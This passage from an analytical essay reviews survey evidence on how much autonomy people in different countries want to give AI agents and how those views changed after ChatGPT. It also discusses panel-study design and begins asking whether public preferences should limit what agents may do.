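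The comparison with driving works less well for government. Nearly everyone agrees that a car should reach the passenger's destination without hitting anybody, so we can compare human and AI drivers by counting crashes. We can't settle whether a country should spend its money on hospitals or on lower taxes in the same way, because people disagree about what the money is for. An AI that made this choice would be setting a goal, however good its forecasts were. Voters could avoid this by choosing the priorities themselves and leaving the AI to work out the policies, but many policies involve further choices between priorities that nobody voted on.

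Existing polls don't help much to settle the dispute. Castro illustrates public resistance to AI with a survey in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community, but people can object to the noise or the electricity bill without having a view on superintelligence. The eight in ten who want AI under human control don't favour either side, since Amodei and Altman both say they want that too. A more useful poll would cover cases in between, such as an AI that runs a cancer laboratory and decides what its human scientists work on. It would also include a question on whether people want humans to keep making some decisions even if AI would make them better. Someone could say yes and still be among the 38% who think AI could make better decisions than their representatives.

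## How preferences differ between countries and cultures

Americans gave most of the answers discussed so far, and people elsewhere may want something different. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge et al., 2024) asked people to describe their ideal AI. Among Chinese participants, 76% chose one that "has autonomy" over one with "little autonomy", compared with 28% of European Americans. This may mean that Chinese people want to hand over more control, but a gap like this can also come from differences in how much people trust the companies and governments behind AI, or in how they tend to answer surveys.

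### How different causes produce the same gap

Suppose 50% of people in country A and 35% in country B agree with the statement "I would let an AI agent make payments from my bank account". Perhaps more people in A just don't want to do the chore themselves.

Differences in trust could produce the same figures even if people in both countries want the same thing. Suppose everyone would accept the agent as long as they expected a refund after a mistake. If 50% of people in A and 35% in B expect one, the survey will show a 15-point gap. People in B have less faith in their banks and regulators, but they don't care more about control than people in A do.

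Survey habits could also be responsible, including the tendency of some respondents to say yes to everything. If only 35% in each country would really accept the agent, but a share *a* of people in A agree with everything, then

*a* + 0.35(1 − *a*) = 0.50, which gives *a* ≈ 0.23.

The whole gap could arise if fewer than one in four people in A answered this way. Other people avoid the ends of a scale, which can distort comparisons of averages. If equally keen people choose 5 out of 5 in A but 4 in B, A's average will be higher.

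Researchers need more than a single percentage per country to account for people's habits in answering surveys. They can ask about opposite statements, such as whether an AI agent may make payments without approval and whether a person should approve every payment, because people who agree with everything will agree with both. They can also compare answers within each country. If requiring a person's approval raises support for an agent from 30% to 50% in country A and from 15% to 35% in country B, it adds 20 points in both, even though people in B are less keen on agents overall.

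### Control and connection in the United States and China

Ge and colleagues analysed answers from 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 people in China. Each participant read about one of six imaginary AI systems, such as one that manages a home or monitors endangered species. Participants rated how important it is for people to control what the AI does and to feel connected to it. They also chose between nine pairs of descriptions of an ideal AI. The table shows three of these pairs.

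| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Chose AI with autonomy over AI with little | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Chose spontaneous AI over AI that mainly does tasks humans planned | 25% | 31% | 63% |
| Chose AI that interacts on its own terms over AI that interacts on people's | 20% | 20% | 52% |

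Ge and colleagues explain the differences with a theory from cultural psychology. European Americans tend to see the individual as separate from the environment and in charge of it, while Chinese people more often see the two as shaping each other. AI is part of the environment, so people who are comfortable being influenced by their surroundings should also be more comfortable with AI that takes the initiative. In a pilot study with 373 other people, Chinese participants did want the environment to have more influence on the person. Barnes, Zhang and Valenzuela (2024) reviewed related research in *AI and Culture* and similarly suggest that individualists may be more likely to see AI as external to themselves and a threat to their autonomy.

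Differences in how people answer surveys don't easily explain these results. People who give everything a high rating would rate both control and connection highly, but the Chinese participants rated control lower than the other groups did and connection higher. Avoiding the ends of the scale could explain their rating for control, which is closer to the midpoint of 3, but not their rating for connection, which is further from the midpoint than the European Americans' rating. The paired descriptions also contain no statement to agree with, so a habit of agreeing wouldn't explain those answers.

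Trust in AI companies or governments is harder to rule out as an explanation, because Ge and colleagues didn't account for it. Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to be the explanation, since the differences remained after they accounted for it, along with age, gender and income. The Chinese participants reported slightly less familiarity than the European Americans, and people who were more familiar with AI considered control a little more important.

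The Chinese participants still wanted control, since their average of 3.72 is well above the midpoint. Wanting an AI to act on its own initiative is consistent with wanting to be able to stop it. Ge and colleagues didn't define "autonomy" for participants, so some may have pictured a lively assistant rather than one that spends money without asking. The choice about whose terms the AI interacts on is the closest measure of views on goal-setting, but an AI could set the terms of a conversation, such as when it speaks, without choosing any goals.

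Within the United States, African Americans were 20 points more likely than European Americans to choose AI with autonomy, although both groups live under the same federal government and can buy the same products. A national average would hide this difference.

More recent evidence is mostly indirect, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) still describes direct cross-cultural studies of people's wishes as scarce. The closest thing to a replication is *AI Eyes on the Road* (2025), a study of traffic cameras. Chinese, European and American participants had similar views on conventional traffic surveillance, but the Chinese participants were more accepting of AI surveillance. A general tendency to say yes should have made them more positive about conventional cameras too, so the gap seems to be about AI. The paper suggests that Chinese people are more used to AI in areas from payments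 to policing, which would fit the familiarity view, but the researchers didn't test this explanation. Drivers are also monitored by these systems rather than using them, so accepting AI cameras is different from wanting an agent of one's own.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that people everywhere saw AI as more human when it was designed to be more humanlike, but the design choices that increased trust in some populations could reduce it in others. This fits the idea that cultures differ in how much connection people want with AI, though it doesn't show how much control they want. The finding may also mean that the lower average acceptance of humanlike AI in Li and colleagues' meta-analysis combines opposite reactions from different places.

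### Fear of AI in six jobs

A comparison of two countries can't show whether culture, government or something else explains a difference in preferences, because the countries differ in all of these at once. *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, first appeared in 2024) surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists.

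Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much warmth, fairness, intelligence and five other traits a person needs to be good at each job. They then rated how much of each trait AI could have at its full potential, and how afraid they were of AI doing each job. The researchers counted a match for each trait on which AI's potential met or exceeded the job's requirement. For example, if a participant thinks a judge's fairness should be 90 and AI could reach only 70, fairness isn't a match.

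As predicted, fear was lower when there were more matches, but only by about one point on the 100-point scale for each match. The number of matches explained 0.4% of the variation in individual answers, but 40% of the variation in the averages for each job in each country.

Both figures can be correct because averaging removes most individual differences. One person may fear every new technology and another none, but these differences largely cancel out in a group of 500. A weak influence on everyone then becomes much easier to see. But much of the 40% reflects differences between jobs rather than countries. Once the model allowed for people fearing AI more in some jobs than in others, matches explained only about 15%.

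Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, at over 64 points, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, at under 53. The results for China and the United States fit those of Ge and colleagues, but the countries don't divide neatly into East and West. Fear did not correlate significantly with a country's wealth, religiosity, individualism or rule of law for any of the six jobs. With 20 countries, a correlation must be at least about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed moderate links. Still, the results count against any simple theory that individualist countries fear AI the most. They also don't support the safeguards view, which might predict less fear where courts and officials are better at correcting mistakes.

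The countries were more alike in which jobs they worried about. AI judges were the most or second-most feared in all 20 countries, and AI journalists were the least or second-least feared in 17. Survey habits can't easily explain this ranking, because a tendency to give high scores would raise the scores for judges and journalists alike. The ranking is some of the best evidence for the fixed-limits view, according to which people in different countries will refuse AI in the same central cases.

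However, people who fear AI judges might still accept them under some conditions, such as a right to appeal to a human, which Dong and colleagues didn't ask about. Their model underestimated fear of AI judges, so people's concerns must go beyond AI lacking the eight traits. They might think only humans should judge people, or worry that nobody could undo an unjust sentence.

People in different countries can also give the same score for different reasons. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), the leading concern about AI is job loss in India and South Africa and system failure in Japan. An approval button might reassure people worried about system failure, but it would do little for people who expect to lose their jobs to a system that works.

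### Trust in companies and governments

Several large international surveys have measured trust in AI, though their main results don't show how much people would delegate to it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG (*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, 2025). Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that 57% of people in emerging economies trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones. People in emerging economies also reported more AI training and literacy.

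India is an emerging economy, so its high level of fear in Dong and colleagues' survey seems to conflict with this result. Indians may trust an AI to translate a letter and still fear an AI judge. A habit of giving high ratings could also raise a country's scores for both trust and fear, which is a good reason not to take either score at face value.

In the sixth round of Global Dialogues, held in August 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project found that trust in AI companies was higher in Asia and trust in public institutions was higher in Europe. Participants in Africa and the Middle East trusted AI moderately and strongly wanted human oversight, while North Americans were optimistic about innovation but sceptical that anyone would be accountable.

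These patterns could affect which safeguards reassure people. Someone who trusts the company behind an agent may accept its promise of a refund, while someone who trusts only the regulator will want a legal right to one. This would help explain the Collective Intelligence Project's finding that demands for oversight often vary with the kind of trust a society has. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* also cites research in which institutional safeguards explained more of people's trust in AI than age, gender or education did. Both results support the safeguards view, but neither shows that better safeguards would lead people to delegate more.

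The regional results are rough, however, because the round had only about 15 people per country. In Asia, 31.9% of participants trusted AI companies, which the organisation calls high. But its *How the World Lives with AI* reports that about 34% of participants worldwide trusted AI companies over the year. The figures come from different sets of rounds, so Asia may have been above average in August, but a third is still a low level of trust. Worldwide, 55% trusted AI chatbots, so some participants trusted the chatbots but not the companies that make them.

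Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on surveys by Ipsos, Pew and others, seems to contradict the Global Dialogues results. It describes people in Southeast Asia as the most trusting of their own governments to regulate AI, and Europeans and North Americans as more sceptical. Both may be right, because Southeast Asia is only part of Asia, and people can distrust their government in general but still trust it to regulate AI. "Asia" is too broad a category to explain what people in Indonesia or Japan want from an agent.

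People also care which country makes and regulates AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries, with nationally representative samples totalling 28,333 adults outside the United States. More people trusted their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China. In a survey by the consultancy EY, only 40% of respondents thought AI made in other markets was as trustworthy as AI made in their own. A Brazilian who refuses to let an American company's agent pay her bills may therefore object to the company being American rather than to the agent acting alone. Pollsters could test this by randomly varying the agent's country of origin.

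### Where people already delegate

EY's survey of 18,152 people in 23 markets has the most direct comparison of delegation between countries. EY sorted the markets into "pioneer", "transitional" and "lagging" groups.

| | Pioneer | Transitional | Lagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 94% | 82% | 77% |
| Use AI that acts without human intervention | 24% | 13% | 11% |
| Have had significant AI training or education | 36% | 19% | 15% |

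People in pioneer markets were about twice as likely as people in lagging ones to have used autonomous AI in the previous six months. This gap is partly a result of how EY defined the groups, because it chose the pioneers based partly on how many people used autonomous AI, along with general AI use and positive feelings about AI.

The training figures are more informative, because training wasn't part of the definition. They are consistent with the familiarity view, though they don't show whether training makes people delegate more.

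Use also depends on what companies offer. EY counted rides in self-driving taxis, which people can't take where there are none, even if they want to. In India, China, Brazil and Japan, EY says its results represent only people with internet access. This probably makes these countries look more enthusiastic than they are, since people who are offline are very unlikely to be using AI agents.

Differences in age could also produce gaps between countries that are unrelated to culture. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* cites a study in which being male, young and well educated was strongly associated with positive attitudes to AI, while national culture was less important. Suppose that in two countries, A and B, 50% of adults under 35 and 30% of older adults would let an agent act alone. If 60% of adults in A are under 35 but only 30% in B, overall support will be 42% in A and 36% in B,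 even though support within each age group is the same.

The three groups of markets were more alike in the limits they wanted. Even people in pioneer markets were concerned about security, control and accountability, and people in all three groups wanted more safeguards. Sarah Liang, who leads EY's work on responsible AI, says this consistency surprised her. EY has a commercial reason to emphasise demand for safeguards, but the result fits Ge and colleagues' finding that all three of their groups valued control. People may still mean different things by control. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* describes a similar problem with accessibility, which people broadly agreed was important but interpreted differently.

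### Guessing one person's wishes from a national average

Even when countries really do differ, a person's country may be a poor guide to their preferences. In Ge and colleagues' study, European American participants rated the importance of control 0.49 points higher than Chinese participants did, a gap of about 0.53 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen European American participant would value control more than a randomly chosen Chinese participant only about 65% of the time. Cultural group accounted for only 5% of the variation in these ratings and 17% of the variation in ratings of the importance of connection.

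EY's results have the same limitation. People in pioneer markets were more likely to have used autonomous AI than people in lagging markets, but about three-quarters of those in pioneer markets hadn't used it either.

People aren't very good at judging what others in their own country think. Dong and colleagues asked participants how afraid most people in their country were of AI in each job. Participants relied heavily on their own fear and tended to overestimate other people's. In South Korea and the United Kingdom, rewards for accuracy didn't significantly improve the guesses. If a company asks its local staff what customers will accept, the answers may therefore mostly reflect the staff's own views.

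Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab summarise the conclusions that Americans and Indians shared in the Industry-Wide Forum, which covered AI agents. They don't give separate figures for each country, so the summary doesn't show how the two groups differ. Even with those figures, if the 503 participants were split evenly between the countries, a gap would have to be about nine percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

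Participants in both countries preferred agents that adapt to their culture over standardised ones, but they wanted agents to ask about their norms rather than infer them from location or language. Ge and colleagues' results suggest that asking is sensible. An agent that gave itself more autonomy with every Chinese user and less with every European American would have gone against the stated preference of 24% of the Chinese participants and 28% of the European Americans. African Americans were split 48% to 52%, so either setting would have been wrong for about half of them.

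## How preferences and use have changed since 2022

If the familiarity view is right, more people should become willing to let AI act alone as more people use it. Use has grown quickly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so some of this change should be visible by now. There is less evidence than the number of polls suggests, because pollsters have often repeated questions about how people feel about AI but seldom about what they would let it do. Researchers in Switzerland did repeat such questions and found that people had become less willing.

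### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

Baumann and colleagues put the same questions to 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and to a separate sample of 1,488 in July and August 2023. By the second survey, 96% had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it. The table shows who people thought should decide, averaged over the survey's seven decisions.

| Who should decide | 2022 | 2023 | Change in points |
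|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 18.0% | 25.5% | +7.5 |
| Human with AI help | 42.1% | 40.6% | −1.5 |
| AI with possible human intervention | 30.0% | 26.1% | −3.9 |
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% | −1.2 |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% | −0.9 |

The share of people who would let AI make the decision, with or without a human check, fell from 37.9% to 32.7%. Most of the drop was in the option with a human check. This does not fit the safeguards view well, since it implies that worried people would choose that option rather than abandon it. But two-thirds of people still wanted humans and AI to share the work in some way, and support for AI deciding alone was already too low to fall much.

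People also rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each decision. Opposition mainly grew stronger rather than more widespread, as the share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9% to 30.1% while the share answering "rather not acceptable" fell slightly.

Acceptance of AI fell significantly for at least four of the seven decisions (four in the paper's main figure, five in its text), and demand for human control rose for five. On a scale from 1 (AI alone) to 4 (human alone), the average answer rose from 2.33 to 2.58 for setting an insurance premium and from 2.55 to 2.81 for granting a loan. Hiring was a partial exception, since the share who would let AI choose whom to interview, with a human always checking, rose from 17.7% to 20.1%.

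The order of AI uses from most to least accepted hardly changed. In both years, people were least willing to accept AI deciding on prisoner release, ending a patient's therapy and hiring. Only about 3% accepted AI ending a therapy without human oversight, whereas around 40% found it entirely acceptable for AI to detect fake news. The stable order fits the fixed-limits view, but the limits moved, much further in some groups than in others. The next table gives average acceptance of AI in the two medical decisions, from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 5 (definitely acceptable).

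| Group | Diagnosis, 2022 | Diagnosis, 2023 | Ending a therapy, 2022 | Ending a therapy, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French speakers | 2.75 | 2.33 | 2.11 | 1.68 |
| German speakers | 2.76 | 2.63 | 2.17 | 2.03 |
| Women | 2.57 | 2.32 | 2.13 | 1.83 |
| Men | 2.94 | 2.80 | 2.20 | 2.07 |

The share of people who wanted only humans to decide on ending a therapy rose from 30% to 56% among French speakers, but only from 28% to 32% among German speakers. Both groups could use the same chatbot, but they mostly follow different media. Baumann and colleagues suggest that differences in how those media described AI may partly explain the gap. They didn't test this, but if it is right, many of the French speakers who wanted only humans to decide in 2023 were reacting to recent news rather than expressing a view they had always held.

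Acceptance of AI in diagnosis fell from 2.68 to 2.40 among people with the least education but barely changed among graduates (2.97 to 2.92). The study doesn't show that familiarity with AI caused this difference, though graduates may have been less fearful because they had used ChatGPT more.

The Swiss results end in the summer of 2023, before most people had heard of AI agents. People may also have pictured something different by "AI" in the second survey, even though they read the same definition. In a later University of Zurich survey, 71% of regular users were convinced that AI helps them work more efficiently, but only a third of them thought it would improve life overall. Half of the public wanted stricter regulation. These questions differ from those in the earlier surveys, so the answers don't show whether the Swiss have since become more willing to let AI decide.

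### More use and a worse mood in the United States

In the Rutgers surveys, the share of American adults using AI for personal purposes rose from 45% in late 2024 to 68% in the summer of 2026, and the share of employed adults using it for work rose from 32% to 44%. Not all of this use is voluntary, since 31% of employed adults said their job requires it. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that daily personal use rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025, while the share who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% to 38%.

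Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to about half in February 2026. The share who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49% in two years, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026). Pew changed its question in between, but the new wording is unlikely to have created the increase. The old question asked whether people had *ever* used a chatbot, which should count more people than a question about current use.

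Over roughly the same period, the share of people in the Rutgers surveys who described themselves as angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. The Quinnipiac University Poll likewise found that AI use increased between April 2025 and March 2026 while opinions of AI became more negative.

Whether Americans have become more negative about AI depends on the year used for comparison. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% of adults think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but about the same as in 2023 (40%).

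The unchanged total also hides a change among the young. In 2023, 30% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, and by 2026 47% did. If they are a fifth of adults, the share among everyone older must have fallen from about

(40 − 0.2 × 30) ÷ 0.8 = 42.5% to (39 − 0.2 × 47) ÷ 0.8 = 37%.

Older adults have become slightly more positive about AI since 2023, while younger adults, who use it most, have become considerably more negative. This is the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity with AI simply made people like it more. Young people may have reasons unrelated to how well AI works, such as concern about jobs. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by 13 points in a year.

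In 2023 and 2026, Gallup also asked respondents to compare AI with people on various tasks. The share saying AI does worse fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of that shift was toward saying AI is about as good as a person, rather than better. Opinion on hiring recommendations didn't change. Doubts about AI's skill have faded a little, which fits the familiarity view, but people don't feel any better about AI overall.

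AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of adults in September 2026 said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Gottfried and colleagues' Pew poll found similar results in February, when about two-thirds said too fast and 2% said too slowly. The small differences aren't a trend, because different organisations ran the polls and only Pew reports a sizeable "not sure" group.

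None of these American trends measures support for autonomy. The questions about anger, expected harm and the pace of development measure general mood. Gallup's comparison of AI with people is about skill, and someone can think an AI gives decent financial advice without wanting it to move her money. The Rutgers question about who should make the final call measures autonomy, but Rutgers' published summary gives results only for 2026. AP-NORC's question on keeping AI under human control comes close, but it also provides only one reading. A company therefore can't infer from reports of Americans cooling on AI whether they have become less willing to let an agent book a flight.

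### The parties changed places

In the Rutgers surveys, overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at about 46% from late 2024 to the summer of 2026, even though Democrats and Republicans swapped positions. Gottfried and colleagues found a similar partisan reversal in trust in the government to regulate AI effectively.

| | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 |
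|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident that AI will act in the public interest | 56% | 44% | 45% | 56% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 54% | 74% | 70% | 61% |

Good Morning America (2026) suggests that the second row changed because a Democrat was president in 2024 and a Republican is now. That probably also explains much of the change in the first row, since AI itself can't have become less trustworthy for Democrats and more trustworthy for Republicans. In 2024 the parties hardly differed on whether American companies would develop AI responsibly, but by February 2026, 65% of Democrats lacked confidence in them, compared with 53% of Republicans.

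This is some of the best evidence for the view that people hold weak opinions about AI. Many people's answers seem to depend partly on who is in charge.

Views on control look less partisan. AP-NORC found that large majorities in both parties want the government to prioritize human control of AI. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans want strict regulation. Democrats are still much more likely to think AI is developing too fast (76%, compared with 54% of Republicans). It would be useful to know whether support for letting AI decide on loans or parole also changes with the president's party. If it does, a limit based on a poll taken under one president may not last under the next.

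### How much people already delegate

In EY's 2026 survey, 16% of people across 23 markets had used AI that acted for them without human intervention in the previous six months. Eleven per cent had let AI refill a shopping cart and pay, 11% had let it manage their finances or banking, 10% had used an agent to buy things, and 9% had ridden in a self-driving vehicle. EY weighted every market equally, so Norway counts as much as India, and 16% isn't an estimate for the world's population.

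Those four shares add up to 41%, so the people in the 16% must have done about 2.6 of the four on average (41 ÷ 16). A small, keen group may be handing over a great deal to AI. Alternatively, some respondents may have ticked every box, a known problem in online surveys, or counted an ordinary repeat order as AI acting for them.

EY has run its survey twice, and both years included one item on AI acting alone, the use of self-driving vehicles. The share of people who had used one rose from 5% to 9%, though greater availability may explain part of the increase. The share who asked AI to diagnose symptoms rose from 19% to 26%, and the share who used it to plan travel rose from 17% to 25%, but in these cases the person still decides what to do.

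Americans are more reluctant to let AI spend their money. In a 2026 YouGov survey, 56% wouldn't allow an AI agent to shop for them at all, and 10% would let it spend $25 or more without approval. Among people who use AI to find recipes, the figures were 34% and 22%. Using AI to choose dinner may make people more willing to let it order the ingredients, though these people presumably liked AI to begin with.

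People can also hand over decisions without using an agent. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that, in the past week, more than a quarter of Americans had acted on an AI answer without checking it, though some of those answers were surely trivial.

The most detailed records of delegation come from software development. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent approve all its own actions about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions or more. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of around 9%, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

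Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth and didn't jump when Anthropic released better models. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users are gradually coming to trust its models, and that the models could already handle more freedom than people give them. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. If Anthropic is right, habit limits AI autonomy more than the AI's ability does, which would support the familiarity view.

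Anthropic points to another explanation. Claude Code originally asked for approval of every action unless the user changed the settings. A newcomer may want the agent to act without asking but take weeks to find the setting, so part of the difference between beginners and experienced users could come from learning the product rather than changing their minds.

Automatic approval has since become the default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says that users had approved 97% of the agent's requests, which suggested that many approved out of habit, and that automatic approval did at least as well as manual review on every measure the company tested. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading them. But with the new default, usage data is no longer a good record of preferences. If 40% of experienced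 users chose automatic approval when they had to look for it and 90% have it once it is the default, the additional 50 percentage points may not reflect any change in opinion.

These users are also very different from the public. They spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, according to Anthropic, while about half of American adults don't use chatbots at all. Many work on code they can test before anyone relies on it and restore if something breaks. A retired teacher deciding whether an agent should pay her bills has less practice in spotting its mistakes and no easy way to undo a payment. Developers' behavior is decent evidence of how skilled people treat an agent when the work is reversible, but it is a poor guide to what she would want after the same number of hours.

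### What growing use would do to support

It is possible to estimate how much more support growing use could produce if the familiarity view were entirely right. In YouGov's June 2026 poll, 52% of daily AI users and 8% of people who never use it would let AI negotiate a major purchase without human oversight. Overall, 28% would. Now suppose that 23% of the public moved from never using AI to using it daily and adopted the views of today's daily users. Support would rise by

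0.23 × (52 − 8) ≈ 10 points,

from 28% to about 38%. Even then, most people would not let AI negotiate for them.

A shift of that size would take a while. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans had used AI, which leaves 37% who hadn't or weren't sure. More than six in ten of that group would have to become daily users to produce the shift (23 ÷ 37). Gottfried and colleagues asked people who don't use chatbots whether they were likely to start within a year. Only 21% were at least somewhat likely to, and 40% were not at all likely. Six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots, and a better chatbot won't necessarily change that.

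Actual growth in use has mostly involved smaller steps, such as from never using AI to using it once a month. If 26% of occasional and weekly users would let AI negotiate, the changes in use that NORC recorded between April and November 2025 would raise support by about four points. YouGov's total implies roughly that 26% figure if the groups are as large as in the Rutgers survey. The margin of error on the difference between two polls like YouGov's is about 5.4 points (3.8 × √2), so a pollster who asked the question at both times could easily miss the effect.

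The larger problem is the assumption that new users take on the views of existing ones. People who already like the idea of delegating have the most reason to use AI, so they will tend to start first. Suppose 28 out of 100 people would let AI negotiate for them, and 30 of the 100 use AI daily. Then 20 more start, including most of the willing people who weren't already daily users. If nobody changes their mind, 28 people are still willing.

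| | Daily users | Willing daily users | Non-users | Willing non-users | Willing overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 18 (60%) | 70 | 10 (14%) | 28 |
| After | 50 | 26 (52%) | 50 | 2 (4%) | 28 |

In this example, daily use has grown by two-thirds and overall support hasn't changed. Support has nevertheless fallen among both daily users and everyone else, because the new users are less supportive than the original users but more supportive than the people who still don't use AI daily. A researcher who looked only at daily users might conclude that experience had reduced their support, when it had no effect on anyone.

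In reality, use probably has some effect. Let *c* be the part of the 44-point gap that using AI causes, and let *k* be the number of points by which support falls in every group for other reasons, such as bad news about AI. The change in total support is then

0.23 × 44 × *c* − *k*.

If use causes half the gap, it adds about five points, which a general fall of five points would cancel. Something like this may have happened in Switzerland, where the share of people who would let AI decide fell by five points while chatbot use spread.

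It is less clear that the worse mood in the United States has made people less willing to delegate. Daily users are far more willing than other people to let AI act, but 48% of them said in the Rutgers survey that they were worried about AI, almost the same share as among all adults. This suggests that worry isn't the main difference between people who will delegate to AI and people who won't. People might become more anxious about AI's effect on society and still hand it their errands, perhaps because they think avoiding AI won't save anyone's job or because they are short of time.

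For some tasks, people who don't use AI are already about as open to autonomous AI as the public overall. EY reports that over a third of non-users would trust it to resolve a customer service problem, while 34% of all respondents would prefer AI to do so without their involvement, although trusting and preferring aren't quite the same. This may be because people dislike waiting on hold whether or not they have used AI.

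### Following the same people

A panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, could separate these explanations. Suppose researchers ask non-users whether they would let an agent negotiate for them, then ask again a year later. Support rises from 15% to 25% among those who started using AI in the meantime and falls from 6% to 4% among those who didn't. Comparing the groups only at the end would suggest an effect of 21 points, which includes the 9-point gap between them at the start. Comparing the change in each group gives 12 points (a rise of 10 against a fall of 2).

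Even that could be too high, because some people start using AI after warming to it for another reason, such as a friend's recommendation. Researchers could deal with this by offering free access and training to a randomly chosen half of the non-users.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed a national panel of 1,241 American adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. The clearest change was a 12.5-point rise in opposition to new data centres nearby. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country barely changed, falling by 1.4 points, well within the margin of error. The researchers didn't ask what people would let AI do, so the panel doesn't directly measure preferences about autonomy.

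The two survey waves help test the view that people hold only weak opinions about AI. The correlation between people's answers in the two waves was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.66 for how often they had used AI in the past month. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept their position relative to others, and 0 that the first answer didn't help predict the second. People were therefore about as consistent in their opinion of AI as in reporting their own behaviour, although the 0.64 excludes those who weren't sure. Americans seem to have fairly stable general attitudes to AI, but these figures don't show whether they are equally consistent about letting an agent spend their money, which most have never had to decide.

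The panel also shows a widening gap between non-users and heavy users, which may come from people changing groups. The share expecting a negative effect rose from 46% to 54% among non-users and fell from 34% to 29% among heavy users. The researchers sorted people by their use in the latest month, and many had moved. Non-users grew from 16% to 21% of the sample, while the share using AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. If people who disliked AI stopped using it, the gap would widen even if nobody changed their mind. The groups are also small enough for chance to play a part.

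That fall in use is odd, because use rose steeply in the other surveys. Some students and teachers may use AI less in the summer. Use can fall between two surveys a few months apart even when it is rising over two years.

Smaller studies have followed people as they used AI. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot over several sessions and came to see it as more competent and useful. They also felt closer to it and told it more about themselves. These changes appeared in every version of the experiment, and the familiarity view depends on this mechanism. But the participants only talked to the chatbot, and people who confide in an assistant may still not trust it with their bank accounts.

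*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. They came to describe themselves as more dependent on AI, while both their positive and negative attitudes towards it weakened, seemingly as it became part of their routine. A study of 114 people can't show how common this is. If it is common, people's enthusiasm or fear won't be a good guide to how much they delegate to AI, and a company could mistake dependence for approval.

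Panels can make the familiarity view look better than it is when critics drop out. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) describes annual interviews about AI with museum professionals, which began with 23 people in 2023 and had 19 left by 2026. Those who dropped out included the only two collection researchers, one of whom had strongly resisted AI. The remaining group sounded more accepting partly because a critic had left. Being interviewed every year may also have encouraged people to tell a tidy story about how they had grown.

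Changes in question wording can also make shifts in opinion harder to measure. In *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026), employees of a state transport department answered questions about trust before and after eight weeks with Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The questions had to change slightly, from what people expected to what they had experienced, so someone's answer could shift because of the wording even if their trust had not changed.

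Testing the familiarity view properly would require a large panel. Annenberg's first wave included 195 people who hadn't used AI in the past month. If about a fifth of them started within a year, in line with what non-users told Pew, researchers would have around 40 newcomers to study. The margin of error for that group would be about 15 points, which is larger than the effect in the example above. Reducing it to five points would take nearly 400 newcomers, and so roughly 1,800 non-users at the start. Researchers would also need to ask about particular tasks, such as paying a bill or choosing whom to interview, because people might become willing to delegate one but not the other.

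## How far public preferences should limit what AI agents may do

Fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision on hiring, but that doesn't settle whether the law should stop an employer's AI agent from rejecting applicants. Getting from the poll to the law takes an argument, and the most natural one has three premises:

1. People who are subject to a power should have a say over its limits.
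2. Surveys and deliberation can show which limits they want.
3. What they want is stable enough to act on.

If all this is true, limits on AI agents should follow public preferences. But people can ask for limits that don't protect them. The most popular limit, having a human check the AI's decisions, may be one of these.

### Majorities and minorities

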